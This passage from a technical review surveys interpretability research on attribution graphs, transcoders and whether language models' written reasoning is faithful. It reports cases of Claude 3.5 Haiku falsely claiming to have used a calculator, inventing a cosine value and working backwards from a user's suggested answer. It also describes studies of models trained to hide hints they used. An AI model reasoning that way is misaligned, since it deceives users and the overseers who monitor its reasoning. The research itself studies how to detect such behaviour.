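Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. This correlation is fairly strong, but it covers only the size of each effect, not its direction, and constrained patching probably guaranteed some of the agreement.

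In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Errors compounded from layer to layer, so the direction of the changes became gradually less accurate, while their size could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that holding the rescaling fixed is part of the cause.

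This matters most for multi-step reasoning, because a route such as Dallas to Texas to Austin has to cross many layers. The graph is good for suggesting such a route but can't confirm it. The figures also come from the smaller model, and Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues also chose Dallas from among their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the examples they present existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in at least one case, and they say their selection is biased by what their tools can detect. The experiment therefore can't support the fifth claim, that the account holds across prompts, or show how often Haiku reasons this way.

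Error nodes account for some of the failures. One prompt, written in scrambled upper- and lower-case letters, asked for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model's answer can depend on one feature keeping another inactive.

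The method also fails to explain attention. It copies the model's attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. This may do little harm in the Dallas example, where the interesting part is what the model does with "Dallas" after attending to it. But the graph left out the important part when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. It traced the correct answer, B, back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how Haiku had picked that option.

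### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill in some of this. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the activation x at the token doing the looking and the activation y at the token it might look at:

score = xᵀ W y

W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If both activations are sums of features, x = Σ aᵢuᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, the score splits into a contribution from each pair of features:

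score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

The full version also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Researchers can list the largest contributions to see which combination of features caused the head to attend where it did. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed Haiku's choice. But the researchers couldn't find out how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

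Another example from Kamath and colleagues shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a model takes the steps a person would. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear sign that it first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Instead, some heads responded when the stated colour matched the banana, and others when it didn't. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model calculated the sum first.

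To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may describe only what happens on that exact prompt.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparser. The retrained model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to explain 90% of the effect that attention carried. The comparison covers ten graphs, and they describe the retrained GPT-2, which may not work the same way as the original. Attention tracing is also available outside Anthropic, through a version by the research group OpenMOSS on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools.

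### A transcoder that skips a step

A further problem concerns the steps themselves. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a tiny network whose workings the researchers had set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

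e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so one of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are zero otherwise. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and i is 0. The network can't get the answer without the intermediate values, because its last neuron has no other inputs.

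The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A reader of the resulting graph would have concluded that the network finds its answer in one step. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers, did recover the second step.

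The sparsity loss helps to explain this. Its penalty on a feature depends on the length of all the vectors the feature writes, joined into one. If a feature writes equally long vectors to four layers, the joined vector is √4 = 2 times as long as each of them, so the penalty is at most about twice that for writing to one layer. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Training therefore favours an early feature that replaces several later ones.

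The true mechanisms of real models are unknown, so the evidence from them is indirect. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top prediction in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

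The two methods also gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma continues the MIT License, a standard software licence, with the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features made the model output "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The model therefore seems to use general information about verbs, and the researchers found no counterpart to this in the cross-layer graph.

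Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version of the problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph hid this. They consider such merging useful when a model only repeats the same information, because it makes graphs much easier to read. But a transcoder can fail to distinguish repeated information from a genuine extra step. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the method on a known GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, but hints that transcoders may break a computation down differently from the model.

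### Objections to the toy example

When the researchers presented the work online, one reader questioned whether the skipped step matters if the transcoder always gives the right output. They replied that a transcoder's purpose is to explain how the model gets its answer. Another reader proposed testing inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the handmade network outputs 1 even though c and d are equal, but a lookup table might not. This reader thought an unfaithful account matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers liked the test but disagreed with the principle, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

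The reader who questioned whether the skipped step matters also found the licence example unconvincing, because the transcoder may simply have missed one feature. The researchers replied that missing such features is the problem, though they accept that the per-layer transcoders could be the ones at fault. Another reader, while training transcoders on Qwen 3, had penalised features separately for each layer they wrote to and saw little change in how unevenly the layers were used. This is one informal result, but it suggests that the way training penalises writing to several layers isn't the whole explanation.

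### A step found and a step not found

A transcoder that tends to skip steps is more likely to miss the intermediate step "Texas" than to show it when the model didn't use it, so the critique does little to undermine Lindsey and colleagues' finding of that step.

However, transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. Olah trained one to imitate a small network that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When the same data point made up 5% of the training examples, the transcoder learned a feature for that point that the network didn't have. In this toy case, training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs removed the feature. A Texas feature in the stand-in would therefore be weak evidence on its own. Activating California changed the real model's answer, which is stronger evidence.

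The critique casts more doubt on the other half of the finding, the direct path from Dallas to Austin. If a transcoder merged the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, it would produce a connection from Dallas to Austin, so some of the apparent shortcut could be the two-step route in compressed form. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions changed whole groups of features, and none blocked only the direct connections. Their evidence that Haiku used Texas is therefore stronger than their evidence that it also used a shortcut.

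If the graph had contained no Texas features, researchers couldn't have concluded that Haiku had memorised the answer. The transcoder might have merged the step into an earlier feature, failed to learn it or left it in an error node. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other rhymes or the transcoder had missed the plans. For the same reason, they say that failing to find dangerous reasoning with these methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

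When a step seems to be missing, researchers can compare the cross-layer graph with a per-layer one, then test the original model where the two disagree. *Unfaithful Circuits* recommends cutting the connection between the layers involved. The model's answer should change if the later layer was using an intermediate result, but not if the earlier layer was only repeating information.

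## What do the biology results show about whether written reasoning is faithful?

In the Dallas experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote only its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also made attribution graphs, their maps of how features influence one another, for reasoning that the model wrote out. If the graph shows a different calculation from the written one, the written reasoning is probably unfaithful. They present one problem where the graph matches the written reasoning and two where it doesn't. They also compare how Haiku adds two numbers with how it describes doing so.

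### A square root and two cosines

In the faithful example, Haiku has to calculate the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64 and using the result, so the written step reflects a real calculation.

The other two problems require the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute, at least not directly. In one of them it claims to have used a calculator. We know this is false without the graph, because Haiku had no calculator, but the graph helps show where the number came from. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that Haiku was guessing. They call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making something up without caring whether it is true.

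They can't rule out a calculation that the graph missed. Haiku could, for example, have used the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1. If every angle is equally likely, then

P(|cos θ| > 0.9) = 2 arccos(0.9) / π ≈ 0.29

whereas the probability would be only 0.10 if cosines were spread evenly between −1 and 1. A model that had learned this pattern could guess better than chance without working out any particular cosine.

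In the last problem, the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku has to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the 5 lead to features for dividing by 5, which lead to features that make the model write an 8 after the decimal point. Haiku writes 0.8 as the cosine, but it got the number by working backwards from the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

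If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76. Someone who checked Haiku's figure with a calculator might assume it was rounded and conclude that the model had calculated it.

The researchers tested this last account by inhibiting each group of features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. Features later in the chain also weakened, but the method may guarantee some of that, as in the Dallas experiment. The researchers report these tests only for the problem with the suggested answer, so the graph is the only evidence that Haiku was guessing in the calculator example.

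The researchers also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at whatever number the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, it always calculated √64 = 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test needs only the model's outputs, and it shows that the suggestion determined the answer to the cosine problem. The graph and the inhibition tests also show how Haiku used the suggested number, which was to divide it by 5.

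### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table of one-digit sums to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these results give the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. The description is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9. But the graph showed the model estimating the whole sum instead of carrying a 1.

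The features for last digits affect what Haiku writes. In a list of academic references, they are also active when the model predicts a journal's year of publication by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds. But this example is less worrying for anyone who monitors written reasoning, because Haiku gave the explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying method first, it might have used those steps to get the answer.

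### From a few examples to a detector

These cases show that a model's internals can reveal a mismatch on particular prompts. We can't infer from them how often Haiku's reasoning is unfaithful, because the researchers chose examples on which their method worked. The prompts are also somewhat artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, whereas someone auditing unfamiliar reasoning wouldn't know to look for a specific step such as a division by 5.

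The graphs don't explain attention, so they can't show why Haiku used the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features for flattery or for using hints were involved.

Researchers ask whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning have internal signatures that hold across prompts, since a classifier could then detect them automatically. Training this classifier requires labelled examples, and the labels determine what it detects. Researchers can label a step as correct or incorrect if they know the right answer, but to label it as faithful they must know what the model computed. They have therefore had to find substitutes for that knowledge.

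### Comparing an explanation with the activations

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) check whether the intermediate answer a model names in its explanation also appears in its activations. They ask the model a two-hop question, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, and then ask it to explain its answer. A second model extracts the intermediate answer from the explanation, in this case Ingmar Bergman. The researchers then use Patchscopes to describe the first model's activations at the last token of "Persona". They count the explanation as faithful if any of these descriptions contains the name given in the explanation.

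The last three columns of this table cover only the questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the right intermediate | Right intermediate found in activations | Explanation counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
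| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, for example when the model names the wrong director and that director appears in its activations. Between 33% and 60% of the explanations for wrong answers counted as faithful, so the score does not measure correctness.

But it mainly measures agreement between an explanation and a readout. Patchscopes may add knowledge of its own, as it did with the invented people, and the model may recall Bergman without using him. Patchscopes may also miss an intermediate the model used, so the 48% to 65% in the fourth column isn't the share of answers the models reached in two steps.

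Bhan and colleagues directly tested whether models use the concepts they mention in their explanations, on a different task of sorting news articles and legal clauses into categories. They removed each mentioned concept from the activations and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. For correctly sorted texts, 53% to 96% of the mentioned concepts mattered, depending on the model and the type of text. This is better evidence of faithfulness, but these explanations list relevant topics and have no sequence of steps to check.

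The researchers also trained linear probes to recognise explanations that their method had labelled unfaithful. The probes' F1 scores, which combine the share of unfaithful explanations a probe finds with the share of its flags that are correct, were between 61% and 75%. On two-hop questions, the researchers steered the model by adding the direction for faithfulness to its activations while it wrote its explanation. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful, according to the same labelling method. Any mistakes in the original labels carry over to both results.

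All these explanations came after the answer, as in Haiku's account of addition. The method hasn't been tried on a chain of thought, where the written steps might help produce the answer.

### Probes for unmentioned hints

Researchers can get a better label by planting a hint, because they can also ask the same question without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. If a model chose B with a hint towards B but chose another answer without the hint, they labelled its reasoning as motivated. If it chose B both times, the hint had only matched the answer it gave without one. The written reasoning may look the same in both cases, and they kept only responses that didn't mention the hint.

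They trained probes on the residual stream to identify the motivated cases. Strikingly, a probe that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading the full reasoning. A probe that read the activations at the end did better, though a more capable monitor than GPT-5 nano might have closed the gap.

This is the closest follow-up to Haiku's cosine problem, and its labels concern faithfulness, not correctness. However, the probe may detect uncertainty rather than motivated reasoning. Models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they don't know the answer, so uncertainty could also predict which answers would change.

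Finding a hint in a model's activations does not show that the model followed it, which is why the paired questions matter. In the study, probes applied to Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B at the end of the reasoning identified the option the hint had suggested more than 86% of the time, even when the model had rejected that option.

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, tried to correct unfaithful reasoning as well as detect it. They found directions for faithfulness in the middle and later layers of models trained to reason in writing. Steering along these directions corrected up to 46% of the unfaithful chains of thought, with side effects below 5%.

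Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works. They planted hints towards wrong answers, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, and measured

change in mentions = (chains that began to mention the hint − chains that stopped mentioning it) / all chains

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, steering Gemma 3 12B introduced a mention of the professor in 22% of all chains but removed it from another 16%, so the net gain was only 6 percentage points.

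The same model did much better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Mentions of the hint rose by 26 points, and the share of hinted answers given without one fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before, so steering seems to have changed its reporting more than its choice of answer. Steering had little effect on the two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

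Nguyen and colleagues point out that a steered model might mention the professor even when the remark played no part in its answer. This would improve the score but make the reasoning less faithful. Their probes also predict only whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Such probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU but only from 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA. The researchers chose the best layer using the test data, which biases even these figures upward.

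A stricter test uses a model that is known to hide its reasons. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They applied cross-layer transcoders made for the original Gemma, expecting them to fail wherever training had added new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. But only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, so the method couldn't separate reading a hint from harmless changes in the format of the response.

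The pattern of failures was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.97). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment. If most of the signal comes from changes in format, though, the two patterns would look alike even without such a mechanism.

### Does the model know the answer before it writes?

Written reasoning could also contribute nothing to the answer if the model has already computed the answer before writing. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for when the answer appears in the activations. They used small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models followed three worked examples in the prompt and wrote B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

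The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing, with no equation appearing in both sets. They then found the first position at which any layer's probe was reliable:

t* = the smallest t for which max over ℓ of accuracy(t, ℓ) > 0.9

In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probes had these accuracies on problems of this type:

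| Variable | Before the written reasoning | During the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B, the intermediate | 29–67% | 95–100% |
| A, the answer | 18–26% | 93–100% |

Before the models began writing, probes for A scored almost exactly 18% on six of the nine. This suggests that 18% is roughly what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit, and that most of the models hadn't started to compute A.

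Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the question had little effect. The model relied most on the relevant text it had written most recently. For instance, "A = 1 + 5" depended on the written "B = 5" and hardly at all on the "B = 2 + 3" in the question.

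They conclude that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it has a causal effect on the answer. This is a weaker property than correctly reporting where each step came from. When Haiku wrote 0.8 as the cosine, it may well have multiplied that 0.8 by 5 to get its final answer. The written step would then have caused the answer while misrepresenting how Haiku got the 0.8.

The result also depends on the kind of problem. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Kudo and colleagues note that Cox's earlier work found this on questions models can answer from general knowledge, but not on a logic task that required working through steps.

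Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well a monitoring model could predict it from the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer earlier than the monitor can, the model had already worked out the answer before the text revealed it. Their score is the difference between the rates at which the two accuracies rise, so a score near zero means that they rise together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on the hardest part of GPQA. GPT-OSS scored 0.44 and 0.23 on the same questions.

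On easy questions, much of the reasoning is unnecessary for reaching the answer. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. But unnecessary reasoning isn't always unfaithful. A person who is confident of an answer may still genuinely check it in writing.

Boppana and colleagues also found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance on this task, so they needed probes that combine information from many tokens. Kudo and colleagues used the ordinary kind, so their failure to find an answer before the reasoning begins is weaker evidence than it seems. Their patching results are more convincing because they don't depend on a probe.

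### Adding features from a prompt with worked solutions

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, looked for features that written reasoning might add to a model. They gave grade-school maths problems to two open models, Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-2.8B. One version of the prompt began with three worked solutions and the other contained only the problem. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features, copied a set S of them from the first version into the second, and measured

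Δ log P = log P(right answer after patching) − log P(right answer before)

In the larger model, copying as few as two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 3.2. If the logarithms are natural, that makes the right answer about 25 times as likely, though it could still be very unlikely. In the smaller model, copying features had no reliable benefit and often did harm.

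In the larger model, random features often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread across many features. The result also means that the experiment doesn't identify any particular feature as a step of reasoning.

The design doesn't test their conclusion that written reasoning makes larger models more faithful. The activations come from the second layer, at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment compares a prompt with worked solutions to one without. It doesn't check any step the model wrote about the problem. The score measures how much the features help the model towards the right answer, which is closer to correctness than to faithfulness.

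### Detecting wrong steps from the graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) came closest to the automatic classifier that Lindsey and colleagues had in mind, although theirs detects errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B with per-layer transcoders and made an attribution graph for each written step. They then gave a classifier a summary of each graph, including the number of active features, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected, but not what they represented.

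The researchers labelled each step as correct or incorrect. A program could do this for arithmetic and for true-or-false logic. For grade-school maths problems, a larger language model did it and people checked a substantial share of the labels. The table gives AUROC scores:

| Type of step | Trained on the same task | Best simpler method | Trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 |
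| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 |

The structure of the graph adds information beyond the model's output probabilities and raw activations, which the simpler methods used. But on a new task, the classifier often did little better than chance, and sometimes did worse than chance. Errors seem to look different in each kind of problem. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

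The classifier also raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 95% of the wrong steps, it flagged 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in the grade-school problems. Zhao and colleagues don't propose it as a practical tool because making a graph for every step takes too much computing power.

In one case, the researchers used a graph to find the cause of an error. The model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two examples were selected, but they show that some of the features behind the classifier's warnings contribute to mistakes.

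*ChainSearch* (2026) also measures correctness, using linear probes on a synthetic task. By the end of the written reasoning, the probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Like the classifier of Zhao and colleagues, they could help to catch errors. Neither method was trained to recognise reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer, and the two problems can occur separately:

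| What the model wrote | Is it right? | Does it match the computation? |
|---|---|---|
| √64 = 8 | Yes | Yes, according to the graph |
| The cosine of 23423 is 0.8 | Roughly, in radians | No, the model worked back from the user's answer |
| It added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 | The arithmetic is right | Only in part |
| 7 × 14 = 98 as the second step | No, it should have added first | Probably, since a multiplication feature caused it |

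A perfect detector of wrong steps would flag the last row and could miss the two in the middle. Faithfulness is harder to label than correctness. A program can check that 14 + 7 is 21, but not that a model got 0.8 by calculating a cosine. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether it changes the answer, which gives them reliable labels for that one kind of influence. A classifier trained on those labels may still fail when the model's unstated reason is not a planted hint.

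## Do models take the steps in order, or by several routes at once?

Under the simplest account of latent two-hop reasoning, a model answering the Dallas question should identify Texas in its earlier layers and use it in later ones. Researchers have tested this account mainly on models with published weights, and it fits some questions much better than others.

### Stronger evidence for the first hop

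Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each reasoning step separately in three sizes of Llama 2. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they changed the song so that the prompt no longer described Stevie Wonder. They then used the logit lens to check whether his name had been more probable with the original song. It had been in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

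To test the second hop, they nudged the activation x in the direction that most increased the probability of the name, which they call recall. They counted a success if the model's output became more consistent with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

d/dα consistency(x + α∇recall(x)) > 0 at α = 0

Here ∇recall(x) is the direction of the nudge and α is its size. The success rate was 64% for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, with chance again at 50%. Larger models were therefore better at identifying Stevie Wonder but no better at using that identification in the next step. All these rates come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they are somewhat inflated.

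Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. The evidence was strong for up to 12 of the 52 types of question and almost absent for others. The second test measures only whether a stronger intermediate would help, not how much the model's answer actually depended on the intermediate. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the route they studied may not be the main one.

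### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to try to locate the two hops in prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When the 32-layer Llama 2 7B answered correctly, the intermediate (John Lennon) first became readable at the word "Imagine", on average at about layer 9, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token, at about layer 16. Readouts and tests that blocked attention between the two tokens suggested that information moved from "Imagine" to the last token mostly in the middle layers.

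This order may explain why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that the early layers can look up may be unavailable to later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too deep in the network, the remaining layers may not be able to retrieve his wife's name.

The intermediate should then appear later when the model fails. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B, where the average layer rose from 8.9 to 11.9. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so the support is modest.

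Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They ran a prompt that the model had got wrong and recorded the activation at one token in a later layer. They then reran the prompt with that activation inserted into an earlier layer at the same token. The early layers could then use a result that the model had originally reached only in later layers. At least one patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token.

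The condition "at least one" makes these figures hard to interpret. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes could be luck. Back-patching also lets the model run some of its layers twice, which might help with any difficult question, whether or not the second lookup was the problem. The experiment does show that many failures can be reversed without teaching the model anything. But nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work, so Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a way to improve models.

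### An intermediate that crowds out the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a different problem in the late layers. They gave Llama 2 7B 568 prompts like "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared how highly the model ranked three people. In 52.3% of prompts, the model completed both hops and ranked the right answer highest, in this case Leopold. It preferred the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother Maria, in 42.4% of prompts, and the equivalent of Mozart's own wife in 5.3%.

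Yu and colleagues traced the common error to information that the model copies from the word "mother" at about layer 28 of 32. At that depth, the copied information still activates some knowledge of Maria's husband, but it raises the probability of "Maria" more than that of his name. They therefore partly agree with the "too late" explanation, but they found that the last layers do contain some of the knowledge for the second hop. When they modified models so that lower layers could use information from higher layers at other tokens, accuracy improved on five sets of reasoning problems.

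In these prompts, the position that held the intermediate had more influence when the model failed than when it succeeded. This counts against treating a readable intermediate as a sign of successful reasoning.

### Questions with no visible intermediate

The models in these studies might also answer some questions without using an intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested this on a small Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They gave it ten example inputs with their answers, then a new input, without describing the task. In one task, the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

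They scored how visible the intermediate was by taking its best position in the logit lens's ranking:

visibility = highest value of 1 / rank across the layers

An intermediate that reaches first place scores 1, and one that never rises above hundredth place scores at most 0.01. The analysis included only correct answers to questions whose separate steps the model also knew. In 82% of these, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. An intermediate that was an antonym was nearly always visible, while one that was a film director almost never was. Two arithmetic tasks with the same structure, adding 10 or 100 and then doubling, also gave different results.

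Visibility had little to do with accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). A better predictor was whether the model's vectors for the inputs and answers differed by roughly the same amount each time:

answer vector ≈ input vector + b

where b is one fixed vector for the whole task. The better this fitted, the less visible the intermediate was (r² = 0.65). If adding b is enough to reach the answer, the model has little need to work out the step in between.

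Failing to find an intermediate does not prove that the model took a direct route, especially as Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each name, which for a film director may be a common first name. They therefore also patched activations from one task into another. For example, they took the activation where the antonym was most visible in a German translation task and put it into the Spanish one. This made the Spanish translation of the new antonym more likely, as expected if the activation contained the antonym. But it increased the likelihood of the German translation slightly more, so the activation must also have contained information about the German task. In general, patches had larger effects where the intermediate was visible, which supports the division into two mechanisms but does not show that the division is clean.

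### When the answer appears before the intermediate

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenged the layer-by-layer order itself. They used questions with two, three and four hops, and included only those for which the model answered both the whole question and every separate step correctly. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject (equivalent to "Dallas") and at the last token of the question. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

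| Hops | First intermediate appears at the subject (average layer) | Answer appears at the last token (average layer) | Questions in which the answer appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions in which both were readable. Two-hop questions follow the expected order on average, but more than a third do not individually. With four hops, the answer usually appears before the model could have worked through the chain. Most earlier studies would have missed this because they used two-hop questions.

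The finding is less general than the paper's title suggests. On the other model tested, GPT-J, the first intermediate appeared before the answer on average at every chain length. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where it tends to produce common names such as countries and cities, so it could produce an answer of that kind at layer 4 by chance. When Liu and colleagues removed the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the average inversion for four hops remained, though under one of their two filters it shrank to less than a fifth of a layer.

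They explain this by proposing that a model recalls facts in two ways. It builds on the subject from layer to layer, as in the simple picture. It also uses the wording of the question to recall likely answers directly at the last token, a process they compare to intuition.

### Adding up two routes

Liu and colleagues express this as a sum. For a two-hop question with subject e₁, relations r₁ and r₂, intermediate e₂ and answer e₃, their formula becomes

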